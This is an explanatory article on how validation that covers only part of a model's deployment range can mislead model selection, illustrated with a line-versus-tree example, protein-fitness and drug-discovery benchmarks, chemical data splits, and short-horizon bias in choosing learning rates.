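# Validation that covers only part of the deployment range, and the direction of its errors

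## What a validation scheme covers, and how the gap can favour the wrong choice

*Model selection* means choosing one machine learning model out of several. A training program adjusts a model's internal numbers until its outputs fit a set of examples well. Developers usually train several models, or the same model under several settings, score each on examples they kept out of training, and use the best scorer. The scoring step is *validation*, and the use that follows is *deployment*. The options being compared are the *candidates*, and the *validation scheme* consists of the data, conditions and score used to choose between them.

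Developers hold examples back because a model that memorised its training examples would score perfectly on them and might be useless on anything else. When the held-out examples are drawn at random from the same pool, memorising the training examples doesn't improve the score on them, so the average error on them is a fair estimate of the average error on further draws from that pool. The slides for LMU Munich's course *Introduction to Machine Learning* give two conditions for trusting this estimate: there must be enough test data, and it must be representative. The second condition tends to fail in deployment, and adding more test data of the same kind doesn't fix it. Cross-validation, which repeats the exercise with a different part of the data held out each time, doesn't fix it either, because it only ever "holds out points that look like training data", as Udell (2026) says in the lecture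 *When validation isn't enough*.

Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, trained models to estimate carbon monoxide levels from the readings of a cheap air-quality sensor on an Italian city road, using only hours before 1 December 2004. Each model gave a range that should contain the true level 95% of the time. On held-out hours from those same months, the ranges from the four methods they followed month by month contained it 93% to 97% of the time. From December to March, the figure for one of the four, a Gaussian process (a statistical model whose ranges widen with distance from its data), was 69% to 74%. The held-out figure was correct for the months it came from but did not measure the model's performance in winter.

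The *deployment range* is all the conditions in which the chosen candidate will be used. The validation scheme tests only part of this range, the *covered slice*. The rest is the *uncovered range*. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data used to develop a model and the data it is later applied to.

It can be hard to tell which part of the deployment range a validation set covers. On any single input, at most 1.6% of the winter readings fell outside the range of the earlier ones, so a check on the inputs would have found little wrong, but winter conditions and an ageing sensor had changed what a given reading meant. Lawal and colleagues also compared two ways of setting calibration data aside in NASA records of turbofan engines, which have many rows per engine. When they picked rows at random, the calibration data included new rows but no new engines, and one common method's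 95% ranges contained the true value for only 90% of rows from new engines. Setting whole engines aside raised that to 96%.

### Four kinds of error

A validation score can mislead in four ways, and extra data of the same kind reliably cures only one of them.

*Sampling noise* is error due to which examples happened to be in the validation set. It shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so quadrupling the data halves it.

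*Optimism* comes from trying many candidates. The candidate with the best validation score is usually good but also a little lucky, and the luck does not carry over to new data. For M candidates and K validation examples, Abu-Mostafa, in a lecture on validation, bounds that candidate's true error by its validation error plus a term that grows like √(ln M / K). Going from 10 candidates to 1,000 raises the term by a factor of only about 1.7. For a fixed list of candidates, the term also shrinks as K grows, much as noise does. But most modern searches use the scores so far to propose the next candidate, and so drift toward whatever happens to suit that particular validation set.

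In *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn found that after 250 rounds of adaptive search, the winner's validation accuracy was too high by 3.3 percentage points on average across 29 two-class datasets. With 100 validation examples, the overestimate was 1.1 times as large under adaptive search as under purely random search. With 5,000 examples, the ratio was 3.3, because the overestimate shrank faster under random search. Public rankings are prone to the same problem. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that, before releasing Llama 4, Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a chatbot ranking whose rules let a few companies withhold scores they did not like.

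If validation overstated every candidate's performance by the same amount, the choice between them would not change. The amounts are often close to equal, but not always. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, reanalysed the records of seven large tuning studies and found that in roughly 10% of cases the search chose a setting that did worse on fresh data than the default or the first one tried. This was rarer with larger datasets. The fresh data came from the same source as the validation data, so a gap in coverage did not cause these results.

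*Level error* is a score that is too high or too low, whatever the order of the candidates. *Ranking error* is a wrong order. Udell reports a case of level error without much ranking error, in three models that forecast US monthly retail sales. On a random split of the months, their R² scores were 0.907, 0.933 and 0.975, where 1 is a perfect forecast. When the models were trained on early years and tested on later ones, they scored 0.378, 0.446 and 0.936. The order was the same, so someone using the random split to choose among the three would have chosen correctly. But it would have misled someone deciding whether the middle model was worth using at all, because repeating the figure from the same month a year earlier scored 0.847 on the later years.

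Ranking error is usually measured by *rank transfer*, which *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal* (Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) defines as the Spearman correlation between the candidates' validation losses and their deployment losses, where loss is any measure of error on which lower is better. A Spearman correlation compares only orderings. A value of 1 means the two orders agree, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Rank transfer describes the whole list, but a developer deploys only the top candidate. If the best two of ten candidates swap places, rank transfer is still about 0.99, even though the developer has picked the wrong one.

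Deployment can be far harder than validation without changing how the candidate models rank. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, points out that model rankings in image recognition have often stayed the same across datasets even when accuracy scores changed. But if a shift changes which candidate is best, selecting by validation performance fails "however accurately validation is estimated", as Nagarsekar and colleagues put it.

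### When the choice flips

A little algebra shows how large the trouble outside the slice has to be. Let a be the share of deployment that falls in the covered slice, V a candidate's average loss there, and U its average loss on the uncovered range. Its deployment loss D is then

D = aV + (1 − a)U.

*Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) splits the expected loss in the same way, into a part where the training data has some presence and a part where it has none. It also shows the limit of importance weighting, a standard correction. If validation covers every condition but in the wrong proportions, with too many summer days and too few winter ones, importance weighting counts the winter days more heavily and recovers the right average. If validation includes no winter days, there are none to weight, so importance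 weighting can correct V in the formula but cannot supply U.

Now take two candidates, A and B, and subtract:

D(A) − D(B) = a[V(A) − V(B)] + (1 − a)[U(A) − U(B)].

Suppose B wins on validation, so that V(A) − V(B) is positive. A is nevertheless the better choice in deployment when the whole right-hand side is negative, and that rearranges to

U(B) − U(A) > [a / (1 − a)] × [V(A) − V(B)].

Validation therefore favours the wrong candidate when the difference on the uncovered range has the opposite sign to the difference on the covered slice and is more than a/(1 − a) times as large, where a is the share of deployment that validation covers. If validation covers half of deployment, the factor is 1. At 90% it is 9, and at 99% it is 99. A developer whose validation covers most of deployment can therefore ignore moderate differences on the rest, but not a candidate that fails there catastrophically.

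The condition does not depend on the number of validation examples. Collecting more of them gives a more precise estimate of V(A) − V(B) but does not change U(A) or U(B).

### A line and a tree

Suppose the truth is y = x + 0.1 sin(8πx), a straight line with a small ripple. Validation covers x from 0 to 1, and deployment is spread evenly from 0 to 2, so a is one half. The score is the average squared error.

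Candidate A is the line y = x, which captures everything except the ripple. The square of a sine averages one half over whole cycles, so the line's error is 0.1² × ½ = 0.005 both inside and outside the slice.

Candidate B is a decision tree, a model that sorts each input through a series of yes-or-no questions about x until it reaches a "leaf", then returns the average of the training labels in that leaf. With enough leaves the tree follows the ripple closely, and in this example its error inside the slice is 0.001. No question separates inputs above x = 1, so they all end in the same leaf and get the same answer, which is 1 in this example. The true value rises from 1 to 2 over that range. The squared error there would average one third without the ripple, which shifts it slightly, to 0.33.

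| | Error in the covered slice (V) | Error in the uncovered range (U) | Deployment error (D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Tree | 0.001 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

The tree's error is one fifth of the other model's in validation but about 33 times as large in deployment. The tree leads by 0.004 inside the slice and trails by about 0.325 outside it. Under the flip condition, any deficit above 0.004 outside the slice would have been enough to reverse the ranking.

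In one sense, more data from the slice makes matters worse, because it lets the tree fit the ripple more closely. The tree's validation error approaches zero, and its lead over the line grows from 0.004 toward 0.005, which is the line's entire validation error. The tree's deployment error still cannot fall below about 0.165. For inputs past 1, the tree predicts a constant, which cannot exceed 1 because no label for inputs between 0 and 1 does. The true values past that point are all higher than 1, so 1 is the best constant the tree could predict.

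The tree would be the better choice for some deployments. If only 1% of deployment fell between 1 and 2, the tree would be better (the break-even is about 1.2%). It would also be better if deployment continued evenly past the slice but stopped at x = 1.2, because the true value would still be close to the tree's frozen value. The line becomes better once deployment extends to about x = 1.26.

Lawal and colleagues found that predictions froze in the same way in a dataset of building designs, where heating load rises with the share of glazing. They trained models on designs with up to 25% glazing and tested them at 40%. Two tree-based methods predicted 22.8 kWh per square metre, the value they had learned at 25%, while the true average was 25.4. The average of five neural networks followed the upward trend and predicted 24.5.

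### What makes the direction predictable

The algebra determines how large a difference in U has to be, but not its sign. Validation data cannot determine the sign either, so it has to come from some known property of the candidates that orders them on the uncovered range.

The tree must have that property because each leaf returns an average of training labels, which cannot exceed the largest of them. Averaging many trees does not remove this limit. *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests* (2019) notes that a random forest, which is such an average, always predicts within the range of responses in the training data. In the paper's forecasts of the coming year's corn yields from earlier years, a random forest failed to beat ordinary linear regression. The predicted direction of the error also depends on the true y continuing to rise past the edge of the slice. If y levelled off at 1, the tree's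 constant prediction would be right and the line's would be wrong.

The argument also depends on the type of tree. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) describes a design that shifts to a Gaussian process as inputs move away from the data in a leaf, so its predictions need not stay flat there. The argument therefore doesn't automatically apply to every model called a tree.

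Often no such property is available, and then the gap makes validation useless without biasing it in a known direction. Lawal and colleagues tuned eight methods on seven engineering datasets, using validation data from the training conditions only, and checked whether the gains carried over to the test. Scores were better when prediction ranges were narrow and still contained the truth. Where test conditions matched or overlapped the training conditions, the correlations between validation gains and test gains were 0.33 and 0.40. Under the hardest shifts, most of them with no overlap, the correlation was 0.04, and the tuned settings beat the defaults 49% of the time. For one method, the choice of kernel, the formula that governs how a Gaussian process behaves away from its data, had an effect whose direction nobody could have predicted from the validation scores. It made the score 419% worse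 on a set of ship-propulsion records and 60% better on the building designs.

Across those same seven datasets, the three methods with the lowest average error in their point predictions under the hardest shifts were all tree-based, so the example of the line and the tree does not show that simple models generally win outside the slice. The typical error of these three methods was 18% to 19% of the target's full range, against 36% for the averaged neural networks. A plausible reason is that a tree's prediction stays fixed outside the slice, so its error grows only by as much as the true value moves, while a network can extend a slope in the wrong direction and has no such limit on its error.

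*Interpretable models for extrapolation in scientific machine learning* (Muckley, Saal and colleagues, 2022) compares straight lines fitted to a single well-chosen feature with random forests and neural networks on nine scientific datasets. When test points were drawn at random, the lines had twice the average error of the complex models. When whole clusters of similar cases were held out, so that the models had to extrapolate, the complex models kept only a slight advantage. The lines' average error was 5% higher, and they were more accurate on about 40% of the tasks.

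A linear model also extrapolates well only if its fitted slope holds outside the range of the training data. Udell fits a line that predicts a day's air-quality index in California from the previous day's, using only days with an index below 300. The fitted coefficient on the previous day's index is about −0.0004, so the line is nearly flat. It predicted an index of 30 for a day when a dust storm pushed the actual value to 7,835.

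## Protein models chosen within the measured range and used beyond it

Protein engineers change a protein's amino acids to try to make it work better. Each altered version is a *variant*, and its *fitness* is a measure of how well it does its job, such as how tightly it binds a target. A laboratory can measure thousands of variants, but these are only a tiny fraction of the possible ones. Engineers therefore train a model on the measured variants, use it to predict the fitness of others, and make those with the highest predictions.

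The aim is to find a variant better than any measured so far, but a validation set drawn from the measured variants contains no such variant. For these better variants, a in the previous section's flip condition is zero, and so is the threshold a/(1 − a). A model's lead in validation, however large, is no reason to choose it unless models that predict ordinary variants well also predict exceptional ones well.

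*FLIP2* (Didi, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) provides seven datasets for testing models under conditions like these, with training and test sets that imitate real engineering campaigns. Simpler models often matched or beat fine-tuned protein language models, large networks trained on huge collections of protein sequences before seeing any fitness data.

### Forty-eight networks at a time

Nagarsekar and colleagues used two of the FLIP2 datasets and tasks from drug discovery to find out when validation still picks a good model. In each run they trained 48 small neural networks that differed in five settings: width (the number of units in each layer), depth (the number of layers), learning rate (the size of each training adjustment), dropout (switching off random units during training) and weight decay (pulling the weights toward zero). The last two are forms of regularisation, which discourages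 a network from fitting its data too closely. Every network trained for 100 passes through the data. The team did not use early stopping, because ending training when the validation loss stops falling is already a way of selecting on validation. They ran each task 20 or 30 times, drawing new settings each time.

Two of the drug-discovery tasks concern properties of molecules. Caco2 is about how easily a compound crosses a layer of intestinal cells, and Lipophilicity is about how readily it dissolves in fat. Another task, GDSC2, is about how strongly cancer cells respond to a drug.

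| Task | Validation examples | Deployment examples | Rank transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caco2 and Lipophilicity, five versions | Similar to deployment in four of the five | Random compounds, or compounds with new core structures | 0.44 to 0.77 |
| Lipophilicity, mismatched version | Familiar core structures | New core structures | 0.72 |
| GDSC2 | Drugs also present in training | New drugs | 0.19 |
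| FLIP2 Amylase | Mutations in the same positions as in training | Mutations at more distant positions | 0.01 |
| FLIP2 Hydrophobic Core | The less fit half of the variants | The fitter half | −0.10 |

(These figures leave out networks that had mostly stopped responding to their input, which matter a great deal on Amylase.)

Nagarsekar and colleagues built the mismatched version of Lipophilicity to make validation fail. The test set held compounds with unfamiliar core structures, and the validation compounds were drawn at random from the rest. Rank transfer was still 0.72, and choosing a model by validation captured most of the improvement available over a random pick, compared with less than a tenth of the available improvement on Hydrophobic Core.

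They also tried to make validation fail by moving the compounds that every network found difficult into deployment and the easier ones into validation. Rank transfer on the GDSC2 data had been 0.19, and in two runs with this new split it rose to 0.83 and 0.71. The networks mostly struggled with the same compounds, so the move raised every network's deployment loss by a similar amount and didn't change their order. The test is circular, because it uses the networks' own errors to choose the split, but it shows that a harder deployment set need not produce a ranking error.

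Distance from the training data is a poor guide too. When artificial splits moved the test molecules' features progressively further from the training set, rank transfer fell only from 0.52 to 0.40 on Caco2 and from 0.74 to 0.64 on Lipophilicity.

### Too cautious on one protein, too flexible on another

The benchmark divides Hydrophobic Core's 24,935 variants at the median fitness, and every training variant is less fit than every deployment variant. In units of the training fitness variance, the network with the best validation loss had a median squared error of 22.9 in deployment, compared with 23.0 for a random pick and 20.6 for the best network available. Even the best network was typically wrong by about four and a half training standard deviations. These figures, too, leave out the mostly unresponsive networks, so a run typically had 34 of its 48 networks left to choose from.

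The network that performed best in deployment typically had twice the learning rate and four times the width of the one that performed best in validation, with less dropout and weight decay. There was no comparable systematic difference on the molecular tasks.

Nagarsekar and colleagues propose that the best settings for prediction within the training range differ from the best settings for deployment because training on the less fit half cuts off the top of the fitness range, while deployment requires extrapolation into it. They measured the difference in settings and describe it as consistent with this explanation. They did not test the explanation by moving the cut-off to see whether the best settings moved with it. A likely mechanism, which goes beyond what they propose, is that narrow and heavily regularised networks keep their predictions close to the training average. This limits errors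 when the validation variants are scattered around that average, but leads to underestimates when every deployment variant lies above it.

Width cannot be the whole explanation. When the team fixed every network at two layers of 256 units, choosing by validation did worse than choosing at random (23.2 against 22.7), partly because the chosen networks had many more inactive units than the best network. Taking the smallest network without using validation also did better than choosing by validation (22.1 against 22.9). The smallest network's learning rate and regularisation were effectively random, and random values were closer to the best ones than the values validation had selected. The result isn't evidence that small networks extrapolate well, because the smallest network and the one chosen by validation typically had the same width, which was too narrow.

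Nagarsekar and colleagues ran two adaptive search programs guided by validation scores. Increasing the number of trials from 8 to 48 improved deployment performance on tasks where the validation ranking carried over, but not on Hydrophobic Core, where both programs did slightly worse than random search.

On Amylase the error was in the opposite direction. Among the networks still responding to their input, the best had about half the width of the validation winner, a slightly lower learning rate and more dropout. This evidence is weaker, since typically only about 11 of the 48 networks qualified. Textbooks lead readers to expect an error in this direction. Roberts (2017), writing about ecological models, warns that when validation data are not independent of the training data, selection favours models that are too complex, because a model can score well by memorising details that the two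 sets share.

The two proteins may have differed because what the networks learned still partly held outside the training data for Hydrophobic Core, but not for Amylase. On Hydrophobic Core, predictions had a correlation of about 0.3 with true fitness among the fitter variants, and the networks had lower errors than a constant guess at the training average, which scored 29.8. A network that followed the learned trend further was therefore closer to the truth. On Amylase, the correlation was about zero, so a flexible network mostly added noise and a constant guess was nearly unbeatable. Similarly, the line won in the line-and-tree example only because y kept rising outside the training data.

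If this is right, an engineer can't predict the direction of the error from the validation gap alone. They also need a reason to think the pattern in the measured variants continues or stops beyond them. On Amylase, the useful information probably has to come from a source other than the measurements. Nagarsekar and colleagues note that protein language models given no fitness data, which ranked variants only by how probable their sequences are, did substantially better there than models trained on the measurements.

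### Why curvature did not replace validation

If validation data can't identify the best network, some property of the trained network might. Nagarsekar and colleagues set out to test *curvature*, which measures how sharply the training loss rises when the weights move a little from their trained values. There is an old idea that flatter solutions generalise better, and the team expected curvature to become more useful as validation became less useful.

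They measured curvature directly, using the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian (the matrix of the loss's second derivatives), which gives the curvature in the steepest direction. They also devised a cheaper proxy based on how active the hidden units are:

P = max over batches of (1/L) Σ ‖A‖² / (n w).

The sum runs over the network's L hidden layers. A is the table of a layer's outputs for a batch of n training examples, ‖A‖² is the sum of its squared entries, and w is the layer's width. P is therefore the average squared output of a hidden unit, taken from the batch where that average is largest. A low value is supposed to indicate a flat solution.

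The proxy comes from a theorem about the last layer. Let R be the largest batch average of the summed squared outputs of the final hidden layer, and let m be the number of training examples. For a network with a single output, the size of the last layer's Hessian lies between R/m and R. This is correct, and almost useless for comparing networks. With 1,000 training examples, a network with R = 1 has a curvature somewhere between 0.001 and 1, and a network with R = 2 has one between 0.002 and 2. Either could be the flatter. (P also departs from the theorem by dividing by width and averaging over layers.)

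On most tasks, P still correlated with the *generalisation gap*, the difference between deployment loss and training loss. But an engineer wants to minimise deployment loss, and a network with a smaller gap can have a higher deployment loss. For example, a network with a training loss of 0.5 and a gap of 0.1 has a deployment loss of 0.6, while one with a training loss of 0.2 and a gap of 0.3 has a deployment loss of 0.5.

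On Hydrophobic Core, sharper solutions did better, the opposite of what a rule that picks the flattest network assumes. Among networks of identical shape, the correlation between curvature and deployment loss was −0.76, compared with −0.05 on the mismatched Lipophilicity task. Picking the flattest network on Hydrophobic Core therefore did worse than picking at random, with an error of 25.3 against 23.0. Combining the proxy with validation lowered the error on the three other main tasks but raised it on Hydrophobic Core, where the combination did worse than validation alone in 22 of 30 runs.

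For amylase, networks chosen by the proxy had a lower squared error than the validation winners in all 20 runs, by a median of 1.39, but the typical chosen network had collapsed and gave practically the same answer for every variant. In that network, 99.8% of the hidden units were dead, meaning that they output zero on every training example checked. Dead units have no activity, so P is close to zero and the network appears flat.

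The collapsed networks, which give every variant the same score, did have low deployment loss on Amylase. Always guessing the training average gives a loss of 1.145, while the best of all 48 networks typically scored 1.13 and the validation winner scored 2.54. Rank transfer on Amylase was −0.75 with the collapsed networks included, because they did badly in validation and well in deployment. But they can't help an engineer decide which variants to make. By deployment loss, the best choice was therefore a model with no practical use, and the validation winner was counted as a mistake.

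Removing the strictly constant networks wasn't enough, because the networks the proxy chose next had 96% of their units dead. The proxy's advantage became statistically indistinguishable from zero only when the team removed every network with more than half its units dead. They devised this check after seeing the result, and recommend that anyone selecting for low activity or low curvature run a similar one. Their networks were small and took plain amino acid sequences as input, so large pretrained models may behave differently.

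### Holding out whole groups

The more usual remedy is to make the validation set resemble deployment. Medicinal chemists have long faced this problem because they work in series, making dozens of close relatives of a promising compound. A random split puts relatives in both the training and test sets, so a model can score well by recognising the family. *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning* (2021) describes an early, extreme case, the Kubinyi paradox, in which the models with the best cross-validation scores did worst on new compounds.

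A *scaffold split* keeps families together by putting all molecules with the same core of rings and connecting chains on the same side. *Leave-one-cluster-out* cross-validation, which is common in materials science, does the same for groups that an algorithm finds in the data, holding out each in turn. Durdy, Gaultois and colleagues (2022) give the example of superconductors in *Random projections and Kernelised Leave One Cluster Out Cross-Validation*. If a model can predict the copper-based family without having seen any of its members, there is more reason to trust it on a family nobody has discovered yet. They also point out that clusters can differ in size by orders of magnitude. Holding out a huge one leaves little to train on, so a bad score may only reflect a shortage of data. They got more evenly sized clusters by transforming the data before clustering.

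A *time split* trains a model on compounds tested before some date and validates it on those tested later. Chemists can imitate a time split when dates are missing. *Validation strategies for target prediction methods* (2019) describes a "realistic split" that trains on large clusters of similar compounds and tests on small clusters and compounds that belong to no cluster, to mimic chemists moving on to new kinds of compounds.

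In the standard comparison of these schemes, Sheridan (2013) asked which one gave an R² closest to that of actual predictions for future compounds. Time splits came closest. Random splits were too optimistic, and a version of leave-class-out, which holds out whole structural classes, was too pessimistic. Sheridan used large datasets from the drug company Merck, according to *Retrospective assessment of rat liver microsomal stability at NCATS* (2020).

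Later work supports Sheridan's finding that random splits are optimistic better than it supports the rest of that ordering. Crucitti and Mosquera Orgueira (2026), in *Train–test splits matter more for evaluation than for performance*, compared fifteen ways of splitting fifteen public Merck datasets, using later-tested compounds as the deployment set. They scored models by the Spearman correlation between predicted and measured values. Holding out whole clusters, with two common clustering methods, overstated the correlation in deployment by a median of only 0.02, with no sign of the pessimism Sheridan found. The definition of a group may explain the difference, because Crucitti and Mosquera Orgueira always used ten clusters, which in a dataset of tens of thousands of compounds are so broad that the split starts to resemble a random one.

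Almendra and Falcao (2026), in *Validation Strategy Dominates Model Choice in Chronological QSAR Evaluation*, found that testing models on later compounds lowered their scores much more than filtering out structurally similar ones. They used published measurements on 14 human proteins and scored models from −1 to 1, with 0 for guessing. The average was 0.72 on randomly held-out compounds. It fell to 0.48 when they removed every validation compound that closely resembled a training compound, while removing the same number at random made no difference. On compounds from later years it was 0.19. Merck's chemists were presumably continuing their own projects, whereas a public database collects the work of many laboratories, so its later compounds can come from entirely different sources. Consistent with this, the typical later compound was less similar to anything in the training set than the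 typical compound that passed the structural filter. A time split imitates deployment well only if the next few years bring the same kind of change as the last few.

These results all concern level error. There is little evidence that a more realistic split helps in choosing between models. Crucitti and Mosquera Orgueira also had each scheme choose among five types of model. The scheme with the largest overstatement, 0.22, was among the best at picking the model that did best on later compounds, and one of the two most accurate cluster schemes was the worst, though the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. They attribute this to an easy test inflating all the scores without changing their order, as with the difficult compounds in GDSC2. Almendra and Falcao likewise found that the scores of four model types overlapped heavily under every split, and that no type was consistently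 free of the drop.

None of these splits addresses the problem on Hydrophobic Core, since holding out a family of variants doesn't put fitter variants in the validation set. The natural equivalent would be to train on the lower part of the measured range and validate on the top, so that validation also requires upward extrapolation. Nagarsekar and colleagues did not try this. It would remove the best examples from the training set, and it would still rely on the next step up in fitness resembling the last one.

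## Learning rates and optimizers chosen from short training runs

A neural network learns through many small changes to its weights. At each step, the training program takes a small sample of examples, called a *mini-batch*, and computes the *gradient*, the rate at which the loss on those examples changes with each weight. It then moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, by the learning rate times the gradient. Because a mini-batch is only a sample, its gradient differs from the gradient over all the data by an amount called *gradient noise*. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, which is called *learning-rate decay*.

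Full training runs are expensive, so developers often compare settings in short runs and use the best one for the full run. Here the candidates are training settings, and the covered slice is the early part of training. The developer cares about the loss at the end of the full run, which lies entirely outside the slice. As with the proteins, a lead inside the slice is useful only if the settings that lead early tend to stay ahead.

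Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) showed in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* that learning rates chosen from short training runs are often too low for longer ones. They named this *short-horizon bias*, where the horizon is the number of training steps before a learning rate is scored.

### Steep and shallow directions

Their explanation uses the *noisy quadratic model*, in which the loss rises with the square of each weight's distance from its best value, and rises more steeply for weights with larger curvature h. Each mini-batch's loss has the right curvature, but its minimum is slightly displaced, which produces the gradient noise.

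Let a be the learning rate (not the share of deployment, as before), and let s be a weight's expected squared distance from its best value. If the misplacement of the bottom has variance 1, one step changes s to

s′ = (1 − ah)² s + a²h².

The first term is what remains of the old distance, and the second is what the noise adds. The loss is half the sum of h × s over all the weights, plus a constant that does not depend on the settings.

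In an example with two weights, the steep one has h = 1 and starts close to its best value, with s = 0.1. The shallow one has h = 0.01 and starts far away, with s = 100. The shallow weight contributes 0.5 of the starting loss of 0.55.

| Learning rate | Loss after 10 steps | After 500 steps | After 5,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 throughout | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 0.05 throughout | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.016 |
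| 0.5, then 0.05 for the last 50 steps | – | 0.019 | 0.014 |

After 10 steps, the low rate gives the lower loss, and the high rate has raised the loss above its starting value. At the high rate, a = 0.5, the noise quickly pushes the steep weight out to s = 0.33 and keeps it there. At the low rate, a = 0.05, the steep weight moves closer to its best value and eventually settles at s = 0.026. By step 10 the high rate has removed about 10% of the shallow weight's loss, compared with 1% for the low rate, but this gain is too small to offset the loss added by the noise.

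By step 500 the high rate has removed over 99% of the shallow weight's loss and the low rate only 39%, so the high rate is now ahead. Nearly all of its remaining loss is noise in the steep direction, and lowering the rate for the last 50 steps brings the loss down to 0.019. The run that used the low rate throughout can't be improved as quickly, because its remaining loss is in the shallow direction. A short run's score adds the two kinds of loss together, even though the noise takes 50 steps to remove and the shallow loss takes thousands.

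If neither rate ever decays (last column), the high rate leads only from about step 43 to about step 1,180. After that, the low rate has had time to train the shallow weight too, and its smaller noise puts it ahead. The bias against high rates is therefore clearest when the long run ends with a decay that the short run omits.

### From two weights to a neural network

Wu and colleagues ran the model with 1,000 weights of widely varying curvature for 250 steps. They compared ways of setting the learning rate and the *momentum*, which carries part of each move over into the next. A *greedy* schedule, which at every step chose the values that would minimise the loss one step later, finished with a loss of 63.86. This was worse than the best constant values, which finished at 42.19. A schedule optimised for the loss at step 250 finished at 4.25.

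The two schedules behaved much as the example suggests. The greedy schedule cut its learning rate very early, which immediately reduced the loss in the steepest directions but left little movement in the shallow ones. The optimised schedule kept its learning rate high for about 50 steps before starting to lower it, and the loss in the steep directions hardly fell during those steps.

They then trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, using the schedule

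learning rate at step t = a₀ / (1 + t/5000)^β,

where a₀ is the starting rate and a larger β means faster decay. They chose a₀ and β to minimise the training loss after 100, 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 steps. The best β for the 100-step horizon was more than two orders of magnitude larger than for the 20,000-step horizon. When they trained for the full 20,000 steps, the schedule chosen at 100 steps ended with a training loss more than three orders of magnitude higher than that of the schedule chosen at 20,000. The differences in classification error were smaller, though the network with the 100-step schedule was still badly undertrained.

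The formula itself must account for part of the large difference in β. In the first 100 steps, t/5000 reaches only 0.02, so halving the learning rate by then takes a β of about 35. Over 20,000 steps, the same β divides the rate by more than 10²⁴, which effectively stops training long before the end. Because a mild preference for lower rates in the first 100 steps produces such an extreme schedule over the full run, the exponents are a poor measure of how strong the preference was, but the schedule still damages the final loss.

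The bias does not depend on that formula. In another experiment, Wu and colleagues adjusted the learning rate and momentum during training, looking five steps ahead each time, on MNIST and on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. The learning rate soon fell to a tiny value, even from widely different starting values, and progress became very slow.

### When the bias disappears, and when it reverses

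Either of two conditions removes the bias in the noisy quadratic model. If there is no noise and the schedule can choose both learning rate and momentum at every step, the greedy choice is also the best long-run choice. The same is true if curvature and noise are equal in every direction, which Wu and colleagues proved for training without momentum. In that case a single number, the distance to the minimum, describes the state of training, and a shorter distance now can only help later. With unequal curvatures, two states with the same loss can lead to very different losses later.

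Real training has both noise and unequal curvature, so Wu and colleagues tried to remove the noise from the comparison by using a single mini-batch for the whole five-step lookahead. The bias reversed, the learning rates became very large, and training became unstable.

The two-weight example shows why. When a fresh mini-batch supplies the noise, the best learning rate for the next step alone is 0.10. When the same mini-batch both sets the step and scores it, the lookahead contains none of the noise present in the training that follows, and the best rate is 1.01. That rate takes the steep weight almost exactly to the minimum of that mini-batch's loss, which is not the true minimum, so the weight's expected squared distance from its true best value rises from 0.1 to about 1.

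Even without noise, a short horizon can favour steps that are too large. Developers often begin a run with *warmup*, raising the learning rate gradually to its peak. Topollai and Choromanska (2026), in *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains*, trained language models of 60 million to 350 million parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights) and found that at high peak rates a longer warmup gave a worse loss early and a better one later. In one pair of stable runs, the run with the longer warmup overtook the other only after both warmups had ended. A short comparison would have favoured the shorter warmup, and so a higher learning rate at the start.

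They explain this with a quadratic bowl without noise, where each step multiplies the loss in a given direction by (1 − ah)². If the peak rate makes ah equal to 1.9, each step moves the weight almost as far to the other side of its best value, so the loss falls by only 19%. At half that rate, ah is 0.95 and a single step removes 99.75% of the loss. A slow warmup spends many steps at these intermediate rates and removes loss that would shrink slowly at the peak rate, but it makes slower early progress in the shallow directions. This is consistent with the result of Wu and colleagues for bowls without noise, because their greedy schedule could choose any learning rate and momentum at each step, whereas a warmup schedule has a fixed shape.

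In the best runs that Topollai and Choromanska measured at 128,000 steps, warmup took up 23% to 39% of training. At low peak learning rates, runs of any length needed little or no warmup.

They also point to earlier studies of language models in which the best peak learning rate often fell as training got longer. A developer who tuned the peak in short runs would choose one that was too high for longer runs, the opposite of the error that Wu and colleagues found. Those studies used different warmup rules, which can change the best peak rate, so the cause isn't settled. The noisy quadratic model could produce the same pattern, since in the two-weight example the low constant rate does better again after about 1,180 steps. The prediction that short runs favour low learning rates therefore applies to runs scored before the noise has decayed away, not to every learning rate that a developer might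 tune.

### Short runs that chose well enough

The strongest contrary evidence comes from Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2020), in *Using a thousand optimization tasks to learn hyperparameter search strategies*. They collected 1,162 small training tasks and used them to build an ordered list of settings to try on a new problem. Each entry fixed eight settings of Adam, a widely used training method, including the learning rate and two kinds of decay. When they built the list from only the first 200 steps of each run, it still beat random search at the full 10,000 steps. This surprised them because they knew of the work on short-horizon bias. They suspect the list did well because a plain list of settings is a simple thing to learn.

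The test was also forgiving in three ways. First, the short runs only had to produce a shortlist, which was scored by its best result after every entry had trained for 10,000 steps. Second, the shortlist was compared with a random draw from a very wide range of settings, many of which fail badly, and 200 steps are probably enough to weed out many of the failures. Third, the full-length score was the average loss over the whole run, which favors fast early progress, although scoring by the lowest loss made little difference. The experiment is good evidence for using short runs to discard hopeless settings, but it doesn't test whether they can rank the good ones.

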